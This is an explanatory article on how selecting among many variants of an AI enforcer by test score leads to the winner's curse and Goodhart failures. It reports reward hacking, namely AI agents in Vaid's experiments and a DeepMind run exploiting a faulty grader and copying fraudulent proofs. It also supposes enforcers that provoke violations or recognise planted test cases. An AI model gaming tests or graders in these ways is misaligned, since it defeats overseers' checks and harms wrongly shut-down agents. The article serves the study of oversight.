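# Goodhart effects in choosing among many variants of an AI enforcer

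## AI enforcers and how variants are chosen

An AI enforcer is an AI system whose job is to detect, block or shut down other AI systems that break rules. Many organisations now run AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and use software tools with little human direction. People cannot read everything that hundreds of these agents write to one another, so an enforcer reads it and acts on what it finds. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) describes a small working example called the Guardian Agent, which is added to a group of cooperating agents. It intercepts their messages, judges whether any agent is acting against the others, and ends the session as soon as it detects one that is.

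Developers can build many versions, or variants, of an enforcer by rerunning the training, rewording the instructions or changing the surrounding code. To choose among them, they need an enforcement score, such as the number of violations caught in a test or attacks stopped. The owners want a variant with high true value, which covers both the harm it prevents and the harm it avoids causing, such as shutting down an agent that had broken no rule (a false positive). Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it measures once people use it to make decisions. The variant with the best enforcement score may therefore score well for reasons other than high true value.

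Even a single enforcer's score can differ widely from its value. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which was forbidden. In one of his 17 experiments, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and was almost perfect at catching cheats, approving just 1 of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the team's shared record, nearly always labeled "rejected", then cheated themselves. An owner who wanted less cheating, not just fewer approved cheats, would have rated that reviewer much lower. Tests of the Guardian Agent covered sessions both with and without an attacker. Attacks succeeded less often with the guardian for every model tested. In sessions with no attacker, a language model rated the group's plans at 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and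 3.56 without it, which is not a significant difference.

### Proposals for AI that polices AI

Narrow forms of automated enforcement are already routine, though they mostly face human offenders. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) points out that banks use anomaly detectors to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. He argues that the United States should extend this approach to power grids, DNA synthesis and disinformation with "defensive AI", a digital immune system that learns what normal activity looks like and contains threats before any human knows of them. He also wants a coalition of public bodies and companies to test such systems so that buyers can trust them. Buyers would then choose by the test results, which would be enforcement scores. *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), a Wall Street Journal opinion article, calls for a network of defensive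 agents because they can react faster than people. It followed Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out and that Anthropic had used AI to stop.

The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* is a much more detailed plan, in which AI agents watch one another. Lightweight sensors read logs and resource use, local "guardians" isolate a suspect process or cut its resources, regional hubs decide harder cases by vote, and a global layer spreads threat patterns and policy updates. The system is meant to respond within 15 to 30 seconds. Under the roadmap, humans make the decisions in 2026 and 2027, and the system becomes almost fully autonomous between 2032 and 2035. The first step is a Detection Challenge, in which participants look for collusion in conversation logs between AI agents that assess insurance claims, without flagging harmless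 coordination. If the organisers ranked many detectors on the same logs and adopted the winner, they would be selecting among enforcers.

Another idea is an AI "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the collective to which individuals hand over power in exchange for order. Many AI systems and humans would band together against any single system that tried to dominate the rest. The arrangement fails if one system grows stronger than all the others combined, and it becomes dangerous if the members collude against people. Recruitment is also a problem, because the case for a Leviathan starts from the fear that competition favours selfish AI systems, and its members would come from that same competition.

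A 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of how current agents police one another when nobody has asked them to. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. They had a bulletin board, private messages and a library to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating. After 57 minutes they had solved 37 problems. One agent then found that the automatic grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, making an unproved statement trivially true without changing its text. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the remaining 34 problems counted as solved.

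According to Clark, 9% of the agents used the exploit outright, 5% used it after first holding back, and 62% never noticed it. The other 24% objected by warning their peers, filing bug reports and proposing repairs to the grader. One announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored integrity. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it, and nobody was reading the channel where they complained. The pattern recurred in independent runs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

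Missing tools may be only part of the explanation, because the grader had also approved every fraudulent proof in the DeepMind library. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent usually cut cheating sharply, but 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Anyone who had kept the few agents with the most proofs accepted by the grader would probably have kept cheats. If the 14 cheating agents produced all of the last 34 proofs, they averaged more than two each, whereas the first 37 came from the whole group of 100.

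### How a selection stage works

If the objectors were given power to act, they would become enforcers, and somebody would have to decide which of them to deploy. In a selection stage, that decision is based on their scores.

1. The team makes N variants, which may differ in training run, weights, prompt or code.
2. It runs every variant on the same test, for instance recorded sessions into which it has planted violations, and computes each enforcement score.
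3. It keeps the variant with the highest score and discards the rest. This is best-of-N selection.
4. It may then build the next batch from the winner, by retraining copies with small changes or by having a language model rewrite the winner's instructions, and go back to step 2.

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, set out a stage of this sort on paper, with a pass mark in place of a single winner. When an agent in their design meets a new attack, it generates several candidate defences. A simulator tries each one against a store of harmless behaviour and computes an "Autoimmunity Rate":

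blocked harmless actions ÷ all harmless actions tested

Candidates above a limit, typically 1% to 5%, go back for refinement. Those that pass go into use and spread to other agents. The design measures both how well a defence protects and how often it misfires. This is an advantage over a count metric, an enforcement score that adds up flags or shutdowns without checking whether each was right. The design is still a blueprint that Shen and colleagues have yet to test at scale.

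Most teams both train variants and select among them, but the two processes work differently. Training adjusts one model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch of scored attempts. Thousands of small adjustments can build up a behaviour that the model did not have at the start. Selection leaves each variant unchanged and can only pick out what some variant already does, so a trick that no variant uses cannot win until a later round adds a variant that uses it. But selection acts on every difference that affects the score, including unrecorded differences and differences in prompts and code, which training does not change. A team that trains each variant on a score and then ranks the variants by the same score is optimising for that score twice.

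Selection can also happen without anyone planning it. Training runs that start from different random numbers produce different models. An engineer who gets a poor result may suspect a bug, retrain the model and stop when the results look good. A colleague may try a dozen wordings of the instructions and keep the best. Both would call this debugging, and neither would record how many variants they tried.

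The omission matters because a bad variant can pass a test by luck, and this becomes more likely as a team tries more variants. Suppose a variant would wrongly block 2% of harmless actions in real use. To pass, it must block fewer than 1% of the test's 200 harmless actions, which means at most one. It has about a 9% chance of passing. If a team tries 20 equally bad variants with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 85%. The report on that variant will show a false-positive rate of 0.5% or less. This result would be somewhat reassuring if the team had tested only that variant, but it should provide very little reassurance to someone who knows about the other 19.

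### Four ways a score comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts Goodhart failures by mechanism. It calls the goal G and the proxy M, and models selection as keeping only the cases where M reaches some threshold c. For enforcers, G is true value and M is the enforcement score. Adding variants works much like raising c, because the best of a thousand usually scores higher than the best of ten.

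**Regressional Goodhart** is the simplest mode. The score equals the goal plus random error:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

Choosing a variant with a high score (M) selects for both high true value (G) and high error. If each enforcer in a trial meets a different random sample of attacks, the top-scoring variant is probably good, but it probably also met attacks that suited it, so its score will tend to overstate its true value (the winner's curse). Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mode as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Selection is still useful, since in their model a higher threshold brings a higher expected G, but the gain is smaller than the score suggests.

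**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a score that tracks the goal in the ordinary range stops tracking it at extreme values. This can happen because the score was always a simplification whose errors were small in the cases people had looked at, or because the relationship between the score and the goal changes past some point. Suppose a test has 60 planted violations, the score counts flags, and each variant flags an action at most once. Among variants that raise 20, 30 or 40 flags, more flags may well mean more violations caught. But no variant can catch more than 60, so one that raises 400 flags has at least 340 false positives, and it still scores higher than the others.

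**Causal Goodhart** comes from the owner's intervention. Suppose that enforcers that read logs closely both raise more flags and prevent more harm. The owner sees that flags and prevented harm are correlated, and instructs every variant to raise more flags. The variants then raise more flags without reading the logs any more closely, so the old relationship between flags and prevented harm no longer holds.

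**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (supposedly historical) example of colonial India, where the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. An enforcer pursuing a high catch count would do something similar if it provoked other agents into breaking rules and then shut them down. The agent could also be a vendor who knows the buyer's test and tunes a product to it.

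The regressional and extremal modes require no intent on the variant's part, only differences among variants, an imperfect score and somebody who keeps the high scorers. The resulting behaviour can still look the same from outside as deliberate cheating. For example, a variant whose routine queries happen to confuse fragile agents into violations, which it then reports, will beat its rivals on catches even if it has no representation of the score. A gaming variant is any variant that scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the score, whether it provokes violations by accident, like this one, or on purpose. Asking whether an enforcer "wants" to cheat will find only those that do it on purpose.

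### What direct evidence exists

The four modes are definitions with toy models attached, and they give no estimate of how large the effects are for enforcers. An experiment could measure this by making several hundred enforcers, ranking them on a flawed score, and tracking the true value of the winner as the number of candidates grows. None of the studies named here did that. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* tested one guardian design across several models. Vaid tested an AI reviewer's effect on cheating but did not choose the reviewer from competing candidates. The DeepMind agents had no enforcement powers.

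The available evidence is indirect, and each kind covers part of the problem. Statistical theory gives exact answers about how far a top score overstates true value, given the size and distribution of the error. In experiments on language models, researchers pick the best of many answers using an imperfect score, then check the choice against a better score. These experiments show how selection affects real AI output, but they mostly select answers rather than enforcers. Tests of AI monitors can supply the missing error rates, usually for one system at a time.

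Armies and police forces judged by counts provide many years of evidence about actual enforcers. But officers understand the count and respond to it, so the adversarial mode mixes with the effects of selection, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Animal breeding is a closer comparison in this respect, because a hen does not know which trait the breeder is measuring. Breeders have also selected on a single number for many generations and recorded what else changed in the flock.

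## Choosing the top score when scores contain error

When random error is the only fault in an enforcement score, as in regressional Goodhart, choosing the top-scoring variant still helps, and the owners can calculate how far to expect it to fall short of its score. Selection does harm when the score also rises with something the owners want less of.

### The winner's curse

A team makes N variants and gives each a score

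S = V + E

where V is the variant's true value and E is random error that averages zero and has no connection with V. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), so the scores do too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Reliability, written h², is the share of that spread that comes from real differences:

h² = variance of V ÷ variance of S

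h² ranges from 0, when the scores are all error, to 1, when they contain no error. We can calculate the top-scoring variant's expected performance in three steps.

1. The top score lies, on average, σκ above the mean score, where κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the maximum reduces to κ = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx. Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to the left of x. κ is about 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.
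2. A variant that scores x points above the mean has an expected true advantage of h²x. With a reliability of 0.5, a variant 10 points ahead on the test is on average 5 points better.
3. The winner's expected true advantage is therefore **h²σκ**, and its score overstates its true value by the rest, **(1 − h²)σκ**.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same two quantities for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They also warn against a common approximation, κ ≈ √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for large N. For four candidates, it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03.

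Suppose the owners care only about the share of violations an enforcer catches. True catch rates average 70% across the variants, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The team tests each variant on its own random sample of 100 violations, which adds error with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points as well. Reliability is therefore about 0.5, and the standard deviation of the measured scores, σ, is about 6.5 points.

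| Number of variants | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true catch rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 86.3% | 78.1% | 8.1 points |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 80.5% | 10.5 points |

The top-scoring variant gets better as N grows, but the amount by which its score overstates its quality grows at the same rate. A team that tested 1,000 variants would deploy a good enforcer, but would expect it to miss about 9% of violations when it would actually miss nearly 20%.

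Smith and Winkler (2006) described this result in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showing that decision makers who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. Hu and Tang also credit Harrison and March, who wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984. Bidders for contracts face a similar problem, because the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs and may lose money on the job. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, agrees that the mathematics is similar. He stresses that an over-optimistic estimate does not make the decision a bad one. In the example above, the top scorer is still the best choice the team could make from the scores it has.

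The curse weakens when some options are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives simulated results for a choice among three options. When all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, which is κ for N = 3. It falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 when they differ by three. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%. A mistake in the original simulation had understated the disappointment (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the middle case).

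All of these results assume that the errors are normally distributed. If a few variants have enormous errors, as might happen if they cheat on the test, the winner's true advantage can shrink as N grows.

### More variants or better tests

The expression h²σκ is a form of the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict progress. Covarrubias-Pazaran, Martini and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles*, write it as

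genetic gain per year = h² × i × σ ÷ t

where h² is heritability, i is how far the selected group stands above the average in standard deviations, σ is the spread of the measured trait and t is the length of a breeding cycle in years. When a breeder keeps only the single best candidate, i is κ. Breeders can raise i by testing more candidates or keeping fewer, and they can raise h² by running better trials or repeating them.

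An enforcement team has the same two options, which can require very different amounts of testing. Suppose the team in the example still compares 100 variants but tests each on 400 violations instead of 100. The error variance falls by three quarters, so reliability rises to 0.8. The winner's expected score drops from 86.3% to 82.8% because luck contributes less to it, but its expected true catch rate rises from 78.1% to 80.3%. That is nearly as good as the winner among 1,000 variants with the short test, and it takes 40,000 test cases instead of 100,000. Judging the short and long tests of 100 variants by their top scores would favor the short test, even though its winner has a lower expected true catch rate.

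Checking answers more carefully also raises reliability. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a score as a weighted average of a verified judgment, with weight q, and an unverified judgment that contains random error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value, reliability in their model is

1 ÷ (1 + (1 − q)²r)

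With r = 1, reliability is 0.5 without verification and 0.8 when verified judgments make up half the score. The formula concerns scientific papers, but it would also suit an enforcement score in which human reviewers check some of the flags, provided that the unverified errors are random.

To use any of these formulas, a team needs an estimate of how reliable its test scores are. Breeders get a similar estimate from the results of selection. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, a study of the plant *Arabidopsis*, divided the response to selection (how far the selected population differed from a control population) by the selection differential (how far the chosen parents had stood above their own generation). An enforcement team could more simply retest its best variants on fresh cases. If the top ten beat the group average by 12 points on the first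 test and by 6 on the second, reliability is about 0.5.

### A winner can still be worse than the current enforcer

When scores are unbiased, the variant with the top score is better than the average *candidate*. But the team may already have a working enforcer, and most of the new variants may be worse than it, because changes to a well-tuned system often do damage.

Hu and Tang work out how large a measured improvement a team should require before it switches. Let μ be the average true effect of the proposed changes, s the standard deviation of those effects and e the standard deviation of the error. With independent errors, the team should switch only if the measured gain exceeds

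−μ × e² ÷ s²

Suppose that new variants are on average 4 points worse than the current enforcer, and that s and e are both 4 points. The threshold is 4 points, and a new variant that scores 3 points better is actually half a point worse on average. If the changes had no average effect (μ = 0), the threshold would be zero, and the common rule of keeping whatever scores better would be right.

The rule "keep it if it scores better" also makes the reported gains less trustworthy. A single variant that is worse than the current enforcer by one standard deviation of the error will pass the rule about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that, when it does, the measured gain overstates the true gain by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The team would then record an improvement of about half a standard deviation, even though the enforcer got worse.

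### When the score counts false positives as successes

So far the error has had no connection with true value. A count metric breaks this assumption. Write

S = C + F

where C is the number of correct catches and F the number of false positives. The owners want catches and dislike false positives, so true value is

V = C − λF

where λ is the harm of one false positive, measured in correct catches. If wrongly shutting down an innocent agent does as much harm as catching a guilty one does good, λ is 1.

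The error in this score, S − V, equals (1 + λ)F, so the variants with the largest errors are those that produce the most false positives. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a related case, the "ignored additional cause", in which a metric partly reflects some factor other than the goal. In their simple model, that factor acts as extra noise. False positives are worse than noise because they raise the score while lowering the true value.

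Suppose that C and F vary independently among the variants and follow normal distributions with standard deviations σC and σF. If a variant scores x points above average, some of those points come from extra catches and some from extra false positives, in proportion to the two variances. For each additional point of score, the expected change in true value is

(σC² − λσF²) ÷ (σC² + σF²)

This applies a general result about how a target variable responds when breeders select on variables correlated with it. Melchinger, Fernando and colleagues (2024) credit the result to the statistician Cochran in *Optimizing selection based on BLUPs or BLUEs in multiple sets of genotypes*.

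The expression is negative whenever λσF² is larger than σC². In an invented example with σC = 3, σF = 4 and λ = 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 5, and each extra point of score comes with an expected loss of 0.28 in true value. The top-scoring variant of 100 is about 12.5 points above average, with about 4.5 more correct catches and 8.0 more false positives, a net loss of 3.5. The top-scoring variant of 10 loses about 2.2, so searching more variants increases the loss. With σC = 4 and σF = 3 instead, the top-scoring variant of 100 gains about 3.5.

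The formula depends on how much the number of false positives varies among the variants, not on the average number. If every variant made exactly 200 false positives, the one with the highest count would also have the most correct catches. But the variant with the highest count could be a bad one if false positives averaged only 20 and varied widely.

A spread like the one in the illustration can easily arise because most of what an enforcer examines is harmless. Suppose a test contains 60 violations and 6,000 harmless actions. If the variants' catch rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, σC is 3. Their false-positive rates need a standard deviation of only 0.07 points for σF to be about 4. Two variants whose false-positive rates both round to 0.3% could still differ by several false positives.

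The assumption that C and F are independent is doubtful, since a more suspicious enforcer will usually make both more correct catches and more false positives. With λ = 1, a positive correlation changes only the size of the loss. In the illustration, the best of 100 loses 2.9 instead of 3.5 if the correlation is 0.5. When a false positive outweighs a catch, a positive correlation makes it easier for selection to do harm.

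λ matters much more. In the illustration, selection does harm once λ exceeds 9/16 (about 0.56). If an enforcer can shut down a hospital's scheduling agent by mistake, λ might be 10 or higher, and choosing the highest count would then do harm even with a σF of 1. If an enforcer only flags cases for a human reviewer, λ might be 0.1, since a false positive takes just a few minutes of the reviewer's time, and choosing by the same count could be useful.

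More precise measurement makes the problem worse. Adding random error with a standard deviation of 5 to the counts in the illustration would cut the loss from choosing the top scorer of 100 to about 2.5, because luck would play a larger part in deciding the winner. A longer test, the remedy for an ordinary winner's curse, would remove some of that luck and be more likely to select the variant with the most false positives. Armies that ranked units by body counts had a version of this problem.

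### Errors that all the variants share

Selection can act only on differences among the variants. Many teams would build all their variants from one base model, so the variants would share many of its faults. If the base model treats every encrypted message as evidence of a plot, all the variants may do so too. A fault they all share does not affect their ranking, so selection cannot remove it.

Choosing more carefully from the same batch helps little. Suppose the variants in a batch average 200 false positives per test, mostly because of the base model, with a standard deviation of 4. Even if the team scored 1,000 variants perfectly and kept the one with the fewest false positives, that variant would still produce about 187. To remove most of the false positives, the team would need variants from a different base model, or further training.

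An error in the test can also affect every variant equally. If the planted violations are easier to spot than real ones, all the scores might be 8 points too high. This would not change the ranking, but the winner's score would overstate its true value by those 8 points plus any inflation from the winner's curse.

Some shared error is useful, however. In the example with 100 violations, each variant was tested on its own random sample, so some variants drew easier cases. If the team tested all of them on the same cases, part of that luck would be the same for every variant and would not affect the ranking. Hu and Tang tested their candidates this way, comparing each with the current version, and error that differed between candidates made up about 44% to 60% of the total error variance. If a common test removed half of the relevant error variance in the example, reliability would rise from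 0.5 to 0.67, and the best of 100 would have an expected true catch rate of 79.4% instead of 78.1%, with no additional test cases per variant.

Shared ancestry can also lower reliability, because it makes the variants more alike. If each variant is again tested on a separate sample of 100 violations, but the standard deviation of true catch rates is 2.3 points instead of 4.6, the error stays the same and reliability falls to 0.2. The best of 100 variants then has an expected score of 82.8% but an expected true catch rate of 72.6%, barely above the average of 70%. The longer test of more varied enforcers produced the same top score with a true rate of 80.3%, so someone who saw only the top score could not distinguish the two cases. A paper by You and colleagues describes the same effect in mature scientific fields, where real improvements become small and reviewers' errors decide more of the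 outcomes.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

The standard remedy for the winner's curse is to shrink each score toward the group mean:

adjusted score = group mean + h² × (score − group mean)

In the first example, the best of 100 variants scored 86.3%. With a group mean of 70% and a reliability of 0.5, its adjusted score is 78.1%, which is what the team should expect from it. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". It is a Bayesian method that combines the variant's score with the prior expectation that a variant resembles the others in its group.

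Companies that test many changes to their websites have the same problem, because they often use one experiment both to choose a change and to estimate its effect. Mudd and colleagues (2025) note that the usual estimates are then too high and the usual confidence intervals are invalid. The bias is larger when the samples are noisy or the threshold for selection is high, and smaller when the true effect is large. Mudd and colleagues propose a method that shrinks each experiment's result by an amount specific to that experiment, so that the outcome depends less on the analyst's initial assumptions.

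When every variant has the same reliability, shrinkage changes the score the owners should expect from the winner but leaves the ranking the same. Shrinkage can change the winner when the team has tested some variants more thoroughly than others. Suppose variant A caught 22 of 25 violations (88%) and variant B caught 320 of 400 (80%), with the same 70% average and spread of true catch rates as in the first example. A's reliability is only about 0.2, so its adjusted score is 73.6%. B's reliability is about 0.8, so its adjusted score is 78%. B is the better choice, although A has the higher raw score.

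Melchinger and colleagues prove a general version of this for plant breeding, where some families of plants get more trials than others. A breeder gets the greatest expected gain by applying one cutoff to all candidates if the scores are properly shrunken, but needs a separate cutoff for each family if they are unshrunken. A team that ranks raw scores from short and long tests together will tend to fill the top places with variants it has barely tested.

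Shrinkage also seems to work on language models, at least on average. Hu and Tang estimated reliability from the scores in their own runs, in which models chose among rewritten instructions. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantages were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought them to within 0.6 points of the results on held-out items. Reliability estimates from a single run were imprecise, so a team with only one batch of variants should not rely on the exact adjustment. It could instead retest the winner on fresh cases and report that score, which excludes the luck that helped the winner in the first test.

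Shrinkage and fresh tests don't correct a score that counts the wrong thing. Shrinkage moves each variant's flag count toward the average, but the variant with the most flags stays at the top. If the counts contain no random error, their reliability is 1 and shrinkage changes nothing. A fresh test would only confirm that the winner raises many flags. Shrinkage also doesn't remove a test error shared by all the scores, because the group mean contains the same error.

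For a count metric, the team has to change the score itself. This is not hard in a test with planted violations, because the team knows which flags are correct. The table shows how the top-scoring of 100 variants would differ from the average variant under three scores, with λ = 1 and the same invented spreads as before (σC = 3, σF = 4).

| Score used for selection | Correct catches | False positives | True value |
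|---|---|---|---|
| All flags (C + F) | +4.5 | +8.0 | −3.5 |
| Correct catches only (C) | +7.5 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Catches minus false positives (C − F) | +4.5 | −8.0 | +12.5 |

Scoring variants only on correct catches turns a loss into a gain. Subtracting a penalty for false positives does better still, even though the variant it selects makes fewer correct catches than the one selected on correct catches alone. The owners must set the penalty by deciding how many correct catches would make up for shutting down one innocent agent.

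## Rare cheaters and extreme scores

Subtracting false positives from correct catches makes an enforcement score harder to game, but a few variants may still exploit a flaw in it. For example, an enforcer might recognise the planted violations by a quirk in their formatting, and so catch every one while missing most real violations. Such a variant can be very rare among training runs and still be likely to score highest when many variants are compared.

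### How a large pool finds a rare fault

Suppose that a share p of training runs yields a gaming variant, that the runs are independent, and that a gaming variant always outscores every honest one. A batch of N variants is entirely honest with probability (1 − p)^N. Otherwise a gaming variant wins, so the chance of choosing one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.5%, this gives:

| Number of variants | Chance that the winner is a gaming variant |
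|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

A team that trained one model and deployed it would run the 0.5% risk in the first row. On average, one variant in 200 games the score however many the team trains, but selection makes the team more likely to deploy one that does. As long as N is much smaller than 1/p, the risk is about N times that of a single model. The risk passes 50% at 139 variants and 95% at 598.

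The team would therefore learn little about the winner by inspecting typical variants. If it examined 20 variants at random, it would find no gaming variant about 90% of the time. The winner of 1,000 would almost always be a gaming variant, but inspectors examining it would still need some way to recognise a fault that the score had missed.

Both assumptions raise the estimate. Variants from one base model may not be independent, because they can share a tendency to cheat. Suppose that one base model in 20 produces gaming variants in 10% of runs and the other 19 never do. The overall share is still 0.5%, but a team that picks one base model and trains 100 variants from it ends up with a gaming winner only about 5% of the time, instead of 39%. (The unlucky team with the bad base model is almost certain to get one.)

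A cheating variant also may not always get the top score. If honest scores follow a normal distribution and cheating adds two standard deviations to a variant's score, the best of 100 variants is a cheater about 15% of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 43%. The risk still grows with N, but more slowly than if cheaters always won.

The original formula still gives an upper limit on the expected loss. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider a pool in which the test mis-scores each candidate with some small probability p. Mis-scoring can change the winner only if it affects at least one of the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected loss in true value is therefore at most that probability times the difference between the best and worst possible candidates, whatever kind of mis-scoring occurs. With 10 variants and p = 0.5%, the expected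 loss is at most 4.9% of that difference, which is fairly reassuring for teams that try only a handful of variants.

### Is a high score merit or error?

A gaming variant that always wins has an all-or-nothing fault, but most errors vary in size. The result of selecting from a large pool then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Gui and colleagues analyze this for best-of-N selection among a language model's answers, but the mathematics applies to any independently produced candidates. They use the earlier model, S = V + E, except that the true value V is bounded above and below and the error E need not be normally distributed.

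The owners can ask whether merit or error better explains a very high score. Suppose half the variants are good (V = 1), half are bad (V = 0), and one of them scores 10. It is either a good variant with an error of 9 or a bad variant with an error of 10. How likely it is to be good depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

The table shows the chance that a variant with a given score is good, for three distributions of error.

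| Score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, each additional standard deviation of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last. An error of 4 standard deviations is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, and an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9. At high scores, merit becomes the only believable explanation, so adding candidates keeps helping. But the improvement is slow, since going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises the expected highest draw from a normal distribution by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

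The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the bell curve. In this example, an error one unit larger is 2.7 times rarer, whether the error is 3 or 99. Merit is a more likely explanation for a high score than error, but an even higher score doesn't make merit more likely. The winner's chance of being good levels off at 73%, and adding more candidates after that doesn't change it.

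Heavy-tailed errors become rarer so slowly as they grow that an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99. A good variant needs one unit less error than a bad one to reach the same score, so a score that high gives almost no information about whether the variant is good. The winner of a very large pool is therefore hardly better than an average candidate. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number of candidates in this exact example is 11. The winner is good about 73% of the time with 11 candidates, 66% with 100, 58% with 1,000 and 52% with 100,000. A variant picked at random would be good 50% of the time.

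A small amount of heavy-tailed error is enough to distort the ranking. If 99.9% of tests have normal error but one in a thousand goes badly wrong and produces a wild score, the wild scores will fill the top of the ranking once there are enough candidates. The smaller the share of wild scores, the more candidates this takes.

The likelihood of heavy tails depends partly on how the enforcer is scored. A catch rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits the size of its errors. A count of flags has no such limit if a variant can flag the same action repeatedly. Rescaling the counts, for example by taking their logarithms, does not help, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores and the same variant would still come first.

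### When the worst variants have the largest errors

In all three cases above, good and bad variants had the same distribution of error. Gui and colleagues also prove that if the error is normal but its spread depends on true value, the winner of a very large pool will come from whichever level of true value has the widest spread of error. If that is the lowest level, the owners would do better to pick at random.

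Suppose the good and bad variants are the same as before, except that the errors of the bad ones have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A variant that scores 1.5 then has a 70% probability of being good. The probability falls to 45% at a score of 3 and to below 0.1% at 6. To score 6, a good variant needs an error of five standard deviations, but a bad one needs only three. At high scores, the wider spread of the bad variants matters much more than the one-point advantage of the good ones.

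A careful variant of an enforcer might score about the same on every test, while a careless one, whose judgments depend on how the logs are worded, does very well on some tests and terribly on others. In a large batch, the highest score would probably go to a careless variant that happened to be tested on logs whose wording suited it. A retest on fresh cases would usually expose this variant. It would not expose a variant that recognises planted violations by a formatting quirk if the new test had the same quirk.

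Social scientists have found the same pattern in human careers. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the people with the very best results may be less able than those just below them, because results are noisy and success makes further success more likely. An enforcer on a live trial could benefit in the same way if it made a lucky early catch and operators then sent it more of the suspicious traffic.

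Rare events can mislead owners in a similar way. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, show that correctly predicting a big hit can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Similarly, the only enforcer variant to flag an unprecedented attack could be the best at detecting attacks, or it could flag anything unusual. Checking how often it flags ordinary traffic would help distinguish the two.

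This result can also arise when skill has no connection with risk-taking. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) model performers whose results in each period are skill plus noise. The average skill of the survivors of selection can rise at first and later fall.

### Why a small trial may miss the fault

Teams will often want to try selecting from a small number of variants first. Suppose an enforcement score is reliable for 99.9% of variants but unreliable for the 0.1% with the highest scores. How many variants would the team have to test before the unreliable scores affected its choice?

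If δ is the share of scores with the fault, the winner comes from that share with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, the same expression as for rare cheaters. For δ = 0.1%, the probability is 1% with 10 variants, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The fault has little effect until N approaches 1/δ, then largely determines the result. In a trial with 50 variants, the winner's true value would almost certainly rise with N, and the team might reasonably conclude that 5,000 variants would be even better.

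Gui and colleagues prove that no finite trial can rule this out. For any number of candidates, they can construct a fault that has an arbitrarily small effect on the results up to that number but eventually removes the whole benefit of selection. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

Ordinary measures of a score's quality are also poor at detecting such a fault because they average over all the candidates. A fault confined to the top 1% can change an average by at most 1% of the range, but with 64 candidates, best-of-N picks a winner from that 1% about half the time.

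A team can learn more from a trial if it measures the true value of every variant in the pool, for example by having experts review all its decisions. It can then calculate the expected true value of the winner for every smaller N without any new tests. In a pool of K variants, the chance that the variant ranked j-th from the bottom wins a random draw of N is

C(j − 1, N − 1) ÷ C(K, N)

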